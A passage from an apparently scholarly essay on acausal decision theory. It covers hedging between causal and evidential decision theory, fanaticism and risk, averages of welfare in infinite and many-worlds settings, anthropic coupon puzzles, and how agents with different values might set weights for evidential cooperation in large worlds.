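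MacAskill and colleagues describe some cases in which ignoring your doubts seems wrong. Suppose box A is certainly empty and box B contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take B alone. Taking the empty box as well makes no difference on CDT but matters a great deal on EDT. Someone who is 90% confident in CDT has nothing to lose by leaving the empty box behind, and it would be odd of her not to. Or suppose that, before you choose in the Moral Newcomb problem, a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5. Buying it seems sensible with so many lives at stake, but neither theory recommends it. On either theory, reading the book and then making the choice that theory recommends (both boxes on CDT, one on EDT) is $5 worse than making the same choice without the book.

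Neither case shows that a credence of 1% can outweigh one of 99%. To show that, the paper uses a pair of cases devised by MacAskill, in which the predictor is almost never wrong. In the first, the transparent box contains a stick of gum, and the opaque box contains a million doses of the cure if the predictor expected you to leave the gum. Leaving the gum seems right. In the second, the transparent box contains a million doses, and the opaque box contains another million and a stick of gum if she expected you to take it alone. Taking both seems right, since on EDT you give up only some gum, while on CDT leaving the transparent box would lose a million lives. EDT favours one box in both cases and CDT favours two, so neither theory alone can give both verdicts, but hedging between them can. The paper also reports a study in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were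 higher for EDT than for CDT. A convinced causal theorist could accept that people think this way and still deny that it is rational.

If you are unsure which decision theory is right, you may also be unsure how to hedge. One alternative to hedging, called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory you find most credible, which here would mean taking both boxes. To weigh this rule against hedging, you would need a further rule, which you could doubt in turn, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They consider it an open question whether you should hedge at all, and argue only that if you should, you should generally do what EDT recommends.

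Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that someone who applies My Favourite Theory to moral theories can make a series of choices with lower expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory she has any credence in. If the same is true of decision theories, that is a reason not to fall back on My Favourite Theory.

But hedging has an awkward result in XOR blackmail, the case of the predictor's letter about termites. Paying is $999,000 better than refusing according to EDT, and $1,000 worse according to CDT. With 1% credence in EDT and the rest in CDT, the hedger weighs 0.01 × $999,000 = $9,990 in favour of paying against 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 for refusing. So she pays, even without correlated agents to raise the stakes. She will refuse only if her credence in EDT is below 0.1%. FDT recommends one-boxing in the Moral Newcomb problem and refusing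 the blackmailer, but even if she put her trust in FDT instead of CDT, she would refuse only if she were almost certain that EDT is false.

### One scale for two theories

To compare nine lives on EDT with one life on CDT, you have to assume that a life counts equally on both. Such comparisons are hard to make between moral theories. If you are torn between a theory about welfare and a theory about rights, neither specifies how much welfare matters as much as a violated right. MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier here, because EDT and CDT differ only in which probabilities they use. An altruist can take the value of each outcome from her moral views and use it in both calculations.

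This might seem to favour EDT unfairly. The paper draws an analogy with total utilitarianism, on which the sum of everyone's welfare matters, and average utilitarianism, on which the average does. Suppose we scale the two views so that they agree about a world with one person. In a world of n people, giving everyone an extra unit of welfare is then n times as valuable on the total view as on the average view, so the total view nearly always determines what we should do. Perhaps it is just as unfair to set EDT and CDT equal in the case where nobody's choices are correlated.

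They reply with a case in which correlation lowers the stakes for EDT. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and box B holds $20,000 for it if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take B alone. Your evil twin, who always chooses as you do, faces the same problem with half the money and gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels one of yours. On CDT, taking both boxes is $10,000 better, with or without the twin. On EDT, taking only box B is $9,600 better without him but $4,800 better with him. With the twin, you would need a credence of more than about 68% in EDT to take only box B, compared with 51% without him.

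So the shared scale does not favour EDT in every possible case. It may still bother someone who thinks a theory shouldn't gain influence just because it makes more things relevant to your choice. She could use variance normalisation, which rescales the theories so that the values each assigns have the same overall spread. If correlated agents raised all of EDT's stakes, the rescaling would cancel most of the increase. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) rejects this kind of rescaling for moral theories because it makes decisions insensitive to what is at stake. Gustafsson thinks it has the same problem with series of choices as My Favourite Theory.

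### Agents who pull the other way

Some agents may be anti-correlated with you, so that they are more likely to take both boxes if you take one. They count against taking one box, as do evil twins, who choose as you do but want the opposite. The case for taking one box therefore depends on the surplus of agents who count in its favour over those who count against it. Suppose all the correlations have a strength of one percentage point and 45% of the agents are anti-correlated. The surplus is then a tenth of the total, and the threshold rises from 1,025 agents to 10,250. If 51% are anti-correlated and there are more than 5,000 agents, EDT favours taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues accept this, but point out that the stakes could still be higher for EDT than for CDT.

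They expect positive correlations to be more common than negative ones. You know of at least one agent who thinks the way you do, yourself, and unless you have some reason to believe you are special, you can infer by ordinary induction that others are more likely to resemble you than to do the opposite of what you do. They add that even if you reject this inference, you shouldn't think the two kinds of agent are equally common, because that would be a striking coincidence.

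The point about coincidence is weaker than it looks, because you can be certain that the numbers are unequal and have no idea which is larger. If you think a surplus of a million correlated agents is exactly as likely as a surplus of a million anti-correlated ones, the two possibilities cancel out in the expected stakes. But if you are 51% confident that the surplus is positive, its expected size is 20,000 agents, far more than the 1,025 you need. The inductive argument therefore only has to be slightly persuasive. The drawback is that the choice between saving ten people and saving one may then depend on whether your confidence is slightly above or below 50%.

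DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, evil twins would be rare. This would strengthen the wager in the Moral Newcomb problem, where it is enough that other people want to save lives. But it would weaken the case for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the proposal that we should help distant agents with different values because doing so is evidence that they help us.

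### Wagers on several premises at once

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) outlines three wagers for the hypothesis that ECL, then called multiverse-wide superrationality, should affect what we do. Reasoning of this kind can apply to any premise that would greatly raise the stakes if true. You might doubt that the universe is large, or that anyone in it is correlated with you, and still act as if both were true because so much more depends on your choice if they are. A follower of EDT can do this without a special rule for hedging, because these are ordinary uncertainties about facts.

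If you doubt several premises, you have to multiply their probabilities. Suppose you have 1% credence in EDT, 10% credence that there is a large population, and 10% credence that its members are correlated with you if it exists. The chance that all three are true is one in 10,000, and the threshold in the Moral Newcomb problem rises from 1,025 agents to 102,500, which is still tiny compared with 10^16. But in ECL you also have to estimate how much each distant cooperator would do for your values, and subtract what you give up to help theirs.

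### Infinitely many agents

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite. If it contains infinitely many copies of you, infinitely many people live whether each copy saves ten people or one. Comparing the total number of lives saved therefore no longer supports the argument, even though having infinitely many copies would seem to strengthen it.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this problem by considering a region around you and letting it grow. The stakes on CDT remain one life however large the region gets, but on EDT they grow without limit, provided that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every sufficiently large region. Taking one box is then better for anyone with any credence in EDT above zero.

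A drawback of this method is that the answer depends on where people are. If you rearranged the same people, with the same welfare, so that everyone the anti-correlated agents save was closer to you than anyone the correlated agents save, you would get the opposite answer. Methods that ignore location avoid this problem, but they leave many pairs of infinite worlds unranked. The paper therefore concludes only that if you want to avoid widespread incomparability between infinite worlds, you will probably have to accept a view that supports the wager.

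### Is this Pascal's mugging?

An argument that works for any credence above zero should make us suspicious. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to create an astronomical amount of value in return. You hardly believe him, but if you maximise expected value, you will hand over your wallet as long as he promises enough. A decision rule is fanatical if tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate its recommendations. Hedging by expected value is fanatical. If your credence in EDT were one in a million, about 11.4 million weakly correlated agents would be enough to make you take one box.

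At a credence of 1%, however, the wager doesn't look much like Pascal's mugging. People insure themselves against less likely things, and 31% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured one box, so it would be hard to justify a credence far below 1% in every theory that agrees with them. The estimates of how many agents there are also don't come from someone who gains if you accept the wager. The infinite version of the wager is harder to defend, since it gives the same answer for any nonzero credence in EDT. And if you have any credence in another theory that gives infinite stakes to taking both boxes, you need some way to weigh one infinity against the other.

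Baker argues that a common remedy for fanaticism, putting an upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, fails when you are uncertain about morality. You probably have some credence in a moral theory without a limit, such as one on which each additional happy life adds as much value as the last, and the stakes on that theory will outweigh the stakes on the others.

Another option is to accept fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that avoiding it is worse, partly because the ranking of your options would then have to depend on remote events that your choice doesn't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. If Wilkinson is right, the wager's resemblance to a mugging is not a decisive objection.

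### Caution about risk

An altruist might instead be cautious and prefer a high chance of doing some good to a small chance of doing much more. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that followers of EDT can't consistently be cautious in this way, at least in a very large universe.

Suppose you can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average. A cautious agent might value an outcome at the square root of the number of people saved, so that each additional life adds less. For her, saving one person for certain is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87, so she takes the safe option. Now suppose one other agent faces the same choice and is certain to choose as she does, and their gambles are independent. If they both take the safe option, they save two people, which is worth √2 ≈ 1.41. If they both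 gamble, there is a 25% chance that they save nobody, a 50% chance that they save three people and a 25% chance that they save six. This is worth about 1.48, so she should gamble.

If 100 such agents gamble, they save 150 people on average, with less than a one in 2,000 chance of saving fewer than the 100 they would save by playing safe, so caution gives them little reason not to gamble. Wilkinson doesn't think the tickle defence blocks this reasoning, because your choice also shows how an agent with your desires responds to those desires.

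He concedes that for any finite number of agents, someone could be cautious enough to keep choosing the safe option, and that under some attitudes to risk, no finite number would be enough to change that choice. If there are infinitely many agents, the option with the higher expected value is certain to turn out better, given a way of comparing infinite worlds much like the one above. He thinks even a modest probability that the universe is infinite is enough, unless the agent's attitude to risk is extreme.

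All this assumes that the gambles are at least partly independent, but some uncertainties are the same everywhere. Suppose the gamble is a new treatment that works only if a certain chemical theory is true. Then n agents either all succeed and save 3n people, or all fail and save nobody. For the agent who uses square roots, gambling is worth 0.5 × √(3n) ≈ 0.87 × √n and playing safe is worth √n, so she plays safe however many others there are. Wilkinson replies that the average still converges if the outcomes of distant agents become less and less dependent on ours, and he finds it plausible that they do. That may be true of local accidents, such as whether a rescue boat's engine starts, but facts about chemistry, mathematics or morality don't become independent with distance.

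The correct decision theory is also the same everywhere, so an altruist who hedges between CDT and EDT is making a single gamble, whose risk correlated agents can't spread out. Caution makes the wager harder to accept but does not necessarily defeat it. Under Lara Buchak's theory of risk, an altruist might square the chance of getting more than the worst outcome, so that a 1% credence in EDT counts as 0.01%. If two-boxing has a value of zero, and one-boxing loses one life on CDT but gains 8.8 lives per agent on EDT, the number of exact copies she needs to justify one-boxing rises from 11.25 to about 1,136. If she instead ignores every chance below some cut-off, and her credence in EDT is lower than that, no finite number of copies will persuade her.

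## Which average is to be raised, and can one agent raise it?

An altruist who can't compare infinite totals might try to raise the average outcome instead. But several different averages are possible, and they can rank the same acts in opposite orders. In an infinite world, an agent acting alone can't change some of them.

### Per person, per region and per unit of branch weight

Suppose a world has two regions of equal size, one with 10 people at welfare 8 and the other with 90 people at welfare 4. Total welfare is 440, which is 4.4 per person and 220 per region. Adding 10 people at welfare 3 lowers the average per person to about 4.27 but raises the average per region to 235, so raising one average is a different goal from raising the other. As long as the number of regions stays the same, the average per region rises exactly when the total does. It is a version of the total that can still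 be used when space is infinite.

"Per person" is also ambiguous. Hurka (1982) points out in *Average Utilitarianisms* that a utilitarian has to combine happiness both across persons and across times. If someone who has lived 80 years at one unit of welfare a year lives 20 more at half a unit, her lifetime welfare rises from 80 to 90, but her welfare per year falls from 1 to 0.9. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) say in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that the choices Hurka identifies generate at least twelve versions of average utilitarianism. Philosophers usually mean the one that averages lifetime welfare over everyone who ever lives.

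The third average belongs to the many-worlds interpretation. If branch i has weight wᵢ and things go as well as vᵢ there, the average per unit of branch weight is

Σ wᵢ × vᵢ

The weights add up to 1, so if they also serve as probabilities, the branch-weighted average is an expected value. Suppose a drug works only if a certain atom decays, and that it saves ten people in branches with 30% of the weight and nobody in the rest. The branch-weighted average is three lives. Someone who thinks that only one of these outcomes will happen, with a 30% chance of success, also values the drug at three lives. Ordinary decision theory therefore already recommends raising this average. A follower of CDT can aim to raise it too, since the branches in question result from her choice. She needs acausal reasons only to take account of branches that split from hers before she chose.

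This leaves open what vᵢ should be. Suppose two branches have equal weight, and one contains one person at welfare 10 while the other contains nine people at welfare 0. Averaging within each branch and then across the two gives 5. Pooling everyone, with each person weighted by her branch's weight, gives (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 9) = 1. Average utilitarians face the same choice about ordinary risk. Tarsney and Thomas use the expected average but mention a rival proposal to divide expected total welfare by expected population, which corresponds to pooling.

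### What one addition does

Start with N people whose average welfare is a, so that their total is N × a. Now add m people whose average welfare is w. The average changes by

(N × a + m × w) / (N + m) − a = m(w − a) / (N + m)

Adding people raises the average only if they are better off than the average, so adding people with good lives can lower it. Making k of the N existing people better off by d each raises the average by k × d / N.

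Suppose the average is 5 and someone adds 1,000 people at welfare 7. In a population of ten billion, that raises the average by two ten-millionths. The larger the population, the smaller the change. In an infinite world, even doubling the welfare of everyone on Earth would not change the average.

The result is different if many civilisations act together. Suppose that each has n people at average a, and that a share f of them each add m people at welfare w. The average then changes by

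f × m(w − a) / (n + f × m)

The rise in the average does not depend on the number of civilisations. If each civilisation has ten billion people, and 1% of civilisations each add a billion people who are 2 units better off than average, the average rises by about 0.002, whether there are a thousand civilisations or a trillion. A follower of EDT can treat her own decision as evidence about f, the fraction of civilisations that add people, much as she does in the donation game.

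Your choice can raise the average of an infinite world only if the agents correlated with you make up a positive share of the whole. A billion copies in infinite space make up a share of zero, and so do infinitely many copies if they thin out fast enough with distance. Exact copies of you would make up a positive but extremely small share of an infinite, uniform space. Looser correlations with a larger share of agents could therefore affect the average far more than exact copies do.

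### Acting as a class

*Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson 2022) discusses infinitarian paralysis. If the universe contains infinite amounts of value, many moral theories seem to imply that nothing we can do is better than anything else. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) considers the suggestion that an agent should choose as if she were choosing for the whole class of agents like her. The class may be able to change an infinite world even though none of its members can. A causal theorist will object that a member of the class still controls only her own act, so the suggestion depends on a theory like EDT or FDT.

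It also needs a way to compare infinite worlds. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines that you can save a life by giving up a family holiday, and that infinitely many people very like you face the same choice. Under EDT, your donation counts as saving infinitely many lives and sacrificing infinitely many holidays. He asks whether one outweighs the other, and on what grounds. We can't answer this by comparing totals, but we can by comparing averages. If a region contains k of these people, their donations save k lives there and sacrifice k holidays, so the exchange is as worthwhile in every region as it would be for one person.

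Averages over infinitely many people depend on the order in which you count them. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 10 and infinitely many have welfare 0. If you alternate between the two groups, the average tends to 5. If you count two people at 10 for every one at 0, it tends to about 6.67, and you still reach everybody eventually. The share f of agents correlated with you also depends on the order. It could be 1% of the population in one order and 50% in another, so who exists and how they fare don't determine how much your class can achieve.

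Counting outwards through space, as MacAskill and colleagues do, at least gives a natural order, but a collection of separate universes may not have one. In inflationary cosmology, where new regions keep forming, physicists get different frequencies depending on how they cut off the infinite volume, and they haven't agreed on which cutoff is right.

Finite changes also make no difference to the average of an infinite multiverse. If only the average mattered, an agent who has no counterparts elsewhere, or who follows CDT, would have no reason to save everyone on Earth. One remedy is to use hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that get larger when you add 1. Building them requires an "ultrafilter", a rule that decides which sets of positions in an infinite sequence count as large enough to settle a comparison. Bostrom objects that the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary. *Evaluating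 the Infinite* notes that if the continuum hypothesis is true (standard mathematics leaves it open), every such choice produces a number system with the same structure. That makes the system less arbitrary, but the value of a particular act can still depend on the ultrafilter. If the running total of an act's benefits goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on for ever, its value is 1 under some ultrafilters and 0 under others.

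Tarsney and Thomas suggest another approach that doesn't require correlation. When two infinite worlds differ only in a finite part, an average utilitarian could compare just that part, counting each life by how far its welfare is above or below the average elsewhere. An agent could then make an infinite world better even if the agent couldn't raise its average. As they acknowledge, the average of an infinite population is difficult to define. But this difficulty disappears if the act doesn't change how many people exist, because the average is then subtracted the same number of times on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

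### The price of a coupon

The effect of correlation is easier to see with only two people. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) adapts the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when you might be one of several copies. In one version, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two identical people in identical rooms if it lands tails. It offers each person it creates a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. No one can tell whether they have a copy, but if they do, both will make the same choice.

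The expected value of buying depends on how the buyer combines the copies' winnings:

- total utilitarian: 0.5 × 2(1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x
- average utilitarian: 0.5 × (1 − x) + 0.5 × (−x) = 0.5 − x

So the total utilitarian buys at any price below two thirds of a pound, and the average utilitarian at any price below half a pound. They agree about the coin and the correlation, but when the coin lands tails, the total utilitarian adds up two people's winnings while the average utilitarian averages them.

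Philosophers usually ask instead how confident a copy should be that the coin landed tails. "Halfers" say 1/2, while "thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three positions she might be in occur if the coin landed tails. Armstrong argues that her confidence doesn't settle what she should do, because it also matters whether she takes the other copy's purchase into account, as EDT recommends and CDT does not. The highest prices worth paying are as follows.

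| Credence in tails | Purchases counted on tails | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Her own (CDT) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | Both (EDT) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | Her own (CDT) | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 2/3 | Both (EDT) | 4/5 | 2/3 |

The two middle rows match, and Armstrong notes that a halfer who follows EDT generally makes the same decisions as a thirder who follows CDT. For an average utilitarian who is a halfer, counting both purchases raises the highest price worth paying from 1/3 to 1/2, because on tails each purchase affects only half of the people being averaged, and the other copy's purchase affects the other half.

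Armstrong's anthropic decision theory uses the ordinary probability of the coin and the link between the copies' decisions instead of these credences. In the standard story, Beauty exists before the toss, and Armstrong asks what she would want her later selves to do. When there is no such earlier person, he assumes that this difference in history shouldn't change the answer. Someone who rejects updateless reasoning could reject that assumption.

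For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong relies on "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how two agents' decisions are related that come true if both agents hold them. If two agents in a prisoner's dilemma both believe that they will make the same choice, both will cooperate, which makes the belief true. An agent who follows Armstrong's theory adopts such a link with anyone who would do the same. He doesn't claim that this is the ideal decision theory, and he says it is incomplete without an agreed way to divide the gains between agents who differ.

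The average utilitarian will pay at most 1/2 if she averages over the copies alone. If she also includes other people in the average, and there are K of them whichever way the coin lands, her highest price is 2(1 + K) / (4 + 3K). This is 0.57 with one other person, 0.65 with ten and 0.66 with a hundred, and it approaches 2/3, the total utilitarian's price, as K grows.

### Average utilitarianism in a crowded universe

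Tarsney and Thomas prove a more general result of this kind. They call everyone who is unaffected by a choice the "background population". If this population is large enough and has average welfare c, average utilitarians rank the options as critical-level utilitarians do, by adding up w − c for each life. The formula for one addition shows why. When N is far larger than m, the denominator is nearly the same for every option, so the ranking depends on m(w − a).

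Suppose there are ten billion people at welfare 1, and you can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever existed, an average utilitarian prefers the first option however many people you could create, because creating them always leaves the average below 1.5. Now suppose there are also ten trillion animals at welfare 0, and you can create 100 billion new people. Raising the existing people's welfare gives an average of about 0.002, while creating the new people gives about 0.016. The average utilitarian now prefers to create them, as a total utilitarian would.

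A background of that size is realistic. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Even when weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, these mammals are equivalent to about ten trillion present-day humans. There may be far more creatures elsewhere, since the universe seems to be at least 100 times larger than the part we could ever reach. But that is a guess about life elsewhere as well as the size of the universe, and Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in it.

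The background population's average welfare, c, matters as much as its size. If the population consists mostly of small animals that die young, c is probably close to zero and may be negative. If it consists mostly of advanced alien civilisations, c could be almost anything. Suppose people on Earth have an average welfare of 5 and the aliens have 8. Each extra person with Earth's average welfare would then count as a loss of 3, even if she enjoyed her life. So an agent who wants to raise the average across a multiverse by creating people would first have to estimate how well life goes in places she can't observe.

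She might avoid this by counting only the people in her causal future. But that would also exclude the distant worlds that give her acausal reasons, and Tarsney and Thomas show that it can give average utilitarians conflicting aims. In their example, A chooses between adding one person at welfare 0, who will die before B makes a choice, and one person at −1, who will live afterwards. B then chooses between adding three people at 5 and adding one person at 6. If A picks the person at 0, B no longer counts him and adds the one person at 6, for an average of 3 by A's count. If A picks the person at −1, B still counts that person and adds the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5, so A picks the person at −1. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5, which averages 3.75 by A's count and 5 by B's.

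### Objections to averaging welfare

Total utilitarianism implies that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one in which a much larger number have lives barely worth living. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and average utilitarianism appeals to people who want to avoid it. But averaging has its own repugnant implications. Suppose the only person in existence has a life of torture, at welfare −100. If you made her life slightly worse, at −101, and created nine more people at −99, the average would rise to −99.2, so average utilitarianism implies that you would have made the world better.

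Another objection to averaging over all lives is that it makes whether you should have a child depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Large populations elsewhere make this worse, since the value of adding the child then depends on aliens as well. The philosopher Kalle Grill proposes averaging within each generation and adding up the results, which makes the Egyptians irrelevant. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that the value of adding a life would still depend on other lives that seem just as irrelevant. A follower of EDT can learn something about distant agents from her own choices, but that doesn't explain why their happiness should affect whether a life here is worth creating.

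Another problem comes from solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only person who exists. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney argues that even a tiny credence in solipsism can determine what an average utilitarian should do, because if it is true, your own welfare is the average. Suppose you have a one in a billion credence in solipsism and otherwise expect a trillion people to exist. You can give up one unit of welfare so that others gain three. If other people exist, this raises the average by two trillionths of a unit. If solipsism is true, it lowers the average by a full unit. Even multiplied by one in a billion, that loss is 500 times larger than the gain, so as an average utilitarian you should keep the unit. Tarsney says this result could be taken as a refutation of average utilitarianism, a sign that it needs its own decision theory, or a new argument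 for egoism.

*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* uses thirder reasoning, on which your existence is evidence for worlds with more people. This greatly reduces the probability of solipsism, but it also favours worlds with infinitely many people, where no individual can change the average.

Acausal reasoning suggests a different escape. If one person in a million will make the same sacrifice if you do, and wouldn't otherwise, then giving up the unit is evidence that the average will be two millionths higher, however many people there are. That is 2,000 times the possible loss under solipsism. But if the correlated share is too small, such as one person in a trillion, the selfish choice is better again.

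### If the average is already fixed

A further objection is that no agent can raise an average across a deterministic multiverse. In many-worlds quantum mechanics, the laws fix the weight of every branch for all time, so the number of happy people across all branches will be the same whatever you "do". On this view, you should care only about your own branch, where your acts can still make a difference.

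But this argument applies equally to a single deterministic world, where it would imply that you have no reason even to pick up a cup of tea. Restricting your concern to one branch doesn't help, because that branch's future is as fixed as the others. Anyone who thinks ordinary choices still have a point needs something like Carlsmith's compatibilism, which works just as well for a multiverse.

When you choose, you are comparing hypotheses about the whole multiverse. In one, people who reason as you do donate in nearly all the branches where they face this choice, and in another they keep the money in nearly all of them. Only one of these hypotheses is true, and it always was, but you don't know which until you have decided. It is a mistake to treat the branches where someone donates and the branches where she doesn't as your two options, and then point out that both exist.

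The objection does hold in one case. If you use a quantum coin to decide whether to donate, you will donate in half the branches by weight and keep the money in the other half. Finding yourself in a branch where the coin came up "donate" doesn't mean that the average is higher. You could influence the average only by choosing whether to use the coin.

None of this shows that branches which have already split from yours depend on your choice. A follower of CDT can accept the reply and still count only the branches that descend from her decision. A harder version of the objection doesn't rely on determinism. In an infinite universe, every possible history may occur infinitely many times whatever anyone does, so the list of histories never changes. To say that a choice makes things better, you have to say that it makes good histories more common, and that requires an order in which to count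 them.

### Where an ethical premise is needed

When an agent's choice is correlated with the choices of others, it is evidence of more of whatever the agent already values, such as welfare for a total utilitarian or paperclips for someone who collects them. Neither EDT nor FDT implies that the agent should raise welfare per person. Someone who wants to raise that average needs average utilitarianism as a separate premise and has to answer the objections to it. Raising the branch-weighted average follows from ordinary expected value, at least for branches that descend from the choice, if the agent has some standard for how well things go in each branch.

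Acausal reasoning helps most when the average to be raised is welfare per region. In an infinite world nobody can change that average alone, but a follower of EDT can have evidence that a fixed share of civilisations will change it with her. She still has to assume that welfare per region is what matters and that some order of counting the regions is the right one.

These differences matter mainly for acts that create or prevent lives. If an act only makes existing people better off, and a fixed share of distant agents do the same, the average rises whether it is taken per person, per region or per unit of branch weight.

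## How would agents with different values settle on a common goal?

An agent who doesn't want to raise any average may still have an acausal reason to serve goals she doesn't share. This is the idea behind evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Oesterheld named it multiverse-wide superrationality in 2017, and some writers still use that name. Ngo (2024) keeps it in *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* because the cooperation need not rest on EDT. Later work includes a formal model by Johannes Treutlein and an essay on the idea's implications by Lukas Finnveden, both from 2023 and both listed in LessWrong's *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*.

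### The suffering reducer

Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where very little remains. She can reduce it a bit further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help build a happy society that makes art and does science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. She doesn't value them herself, so she would normally choose to reduce suffering.

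An agent who wants to reduce suffering may have few easy ways left to do so in its own world. Elsewhere in the multiverse, there may be an agent who cares mainly about art and whose world already has plenty of it, but also a great deal of suffering. The art lover has few easy ways left to promote art, but could relieve that suffering with little loss to her own goal. If the two agents reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to help the art lover is evidence that the art lover will help too, and both gain if each works on the other's goal.

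Oesterheld also works out a symmetrical case with n agents, who all have unrelated goals and whose decisions are perfectly correlated. Each can produce b units for her own goal, or c units for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help, each of the n agents has a k/n chance of picking you, so you expect to receive n × (k/n) × c = k × c units. Helping is better whenever k × c is greater than b. Your own values therefore get no priority, however many agents there are. With k = 1, for example, you should prefer 1.01 units for a random agent's goal to 1 unit for your own.

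### Why one weighted sum

Outside such simple cases, agents in different worlds have different options, and it is unclear what one agent's act indicates about another's. Oesterheld proposes that they all adopt the same compromise goal and that each pursue it with whatever options she has.

He uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to show what form this goal should take. Suppose that whenever every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise goal ranks it at least as high. If the cooperators' preferences and the compromise goal can all be expressed as utility functions, the compromise must then be equivalent to a weighted sum:

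U* = Σ λᵢ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the utility function of cooperator i, and λᵢ is its weight, which need not be negative. The theorem does not otherwise specify the weights, so an agent could satisfy it by putting all the weight on her own values.

Everyone should use the same weights because they would otherwise miss some gains from trade. Suppose Alice counts her own values twice as heavily as Bob's, while Bob counts the two equally. If each can shift effort gradually, Alice will stop helping Bob at the point where giving up 1 more unit would bring him 2. Bob will stop where giving up 1 more unit would bring her 1. Both could then do better if Alice gave up 1 more unit to bring Bob 2, and Bob gave up 1.5 units to bring Alice 1.5. Each would gain half a unit overall.

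Unless the agents all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, some other outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. Oesterheld was only moderately confident that this holds in general. Treutlein (2023) proves it in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* for agents whose trade-offs are smooth and whose total utility is the sum of their utilities from each place.

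Requiring utilities to add up place by place also lets an agent maximise the compromise goal where she lives without knowing what anyone else is doing. Total utilitarians meet this requirement, but average utilitarians do not. Someone who wants at least one proof of the Riemann hypothesis to exist somewhere in the multiverse, but places no value on a second, also fails to meet it.

Agents with goals like these can agree on what they want and still not know who should act. Oesterheld adapts a game of Hofstadter's in which a trillionaire writes to 20 people and promises a billion dollars to each person who replies, but only if exactly five do. If the 20 have no way to tell themselves apart, their best strategy is for each to reply with a probability of 1/4, which gives about a 20% chance that exactly five reply. If their letters were numbered, they might all guess that numbers 1 to 5 should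 reply, but agents in separate universes don't have a numbered list.

### Setting the weights

Giving every utility function a weight of 1 isn't necessarily fair, because utility functions have no natural scale. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by 100 doesn't change her preferences, but it makes them count 100 times as much in the sum.

One remedy is to rescale each agent's utility function so that its best outcome scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then have no reason to take part. A millionaire who gives a beggar's wishes equal weight spends half her fortune on them and gets little back. Even between agents with equal resources, one who cares mostly about a single, rarely attainable outcome will lose nearly every time to one who sorts outcomes into good and bad, because the second agent usually has far more at stake on this scale.

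Variance normalisation, which gives the utility functions the same spread, has a better theoretical basis, since under certain assumptions it gives everyone equal voting power. Oesterheld thought it promising. Treutlein rejects it, using a case in which one player can give up 1 unit of utility to give another player 3, but the other player cannot help her. Their utilities have the same variance, so the rule weights them equally and requires her to make the sacrifice. This leaves her worse off than she would have been without the compromise.

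Even if agents can compare their units of value, the choice that produces the highest total may leave one value system worse off. Suppose that 90% of agents hold values A and 10% hold values B, and that each agent can make 1 unit for her own values or 3 for the other's. If they all serve their own values, A gets 0.9 units per agent and B gets 0.1. If they all serve the other's values, A gets 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and B gets 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The total triples, so someone who gives the two value systems equal weight will recommend switching, even though A loses two thirds of what it had.

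If we instead give equal weight to each agent, A counts nine times as much as B, because nine times as many agents hold it. Everyone should then work for A, which gets 1.2 units per agent, and B gets nothing. So on either reading of "equal weights", one side would be better off without the compromise.

Both sides can gain if all the B agents switch but only a share s of the A agents do (or if each A agent switches a share s of their resources). A then gets 0.9 × (1 − s) + 0.3, which is more than 0.9 if s is below 1/3. B gets 2.7 × s, which is more than 0.1 if s is above 1/27. But no choice of weights singles out a value of s in this range. If A counts more than three times as much as B, everyone should work for A. If A counts less than three times but more than a third as much, everyone should switch. If A counts exactly three times as much, an A agent's two options score the same, so the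 weighted sum doesn't determine how many A agents should switch. Suitable weights are easier to find when returns diminish, because a small change in the weights then leads to a small change in what agents do.

Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give everyone the same expected gain from the compromise. He admits that this is underspecified. It requires comparing gains between agents, and it leaves open what to measure the gains against and whether a value system with more holders or more resources should get more. In the illustration, equal gains would mean s = 1/9, with A and B each gaining 0.2.

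### Choosing before you know your place

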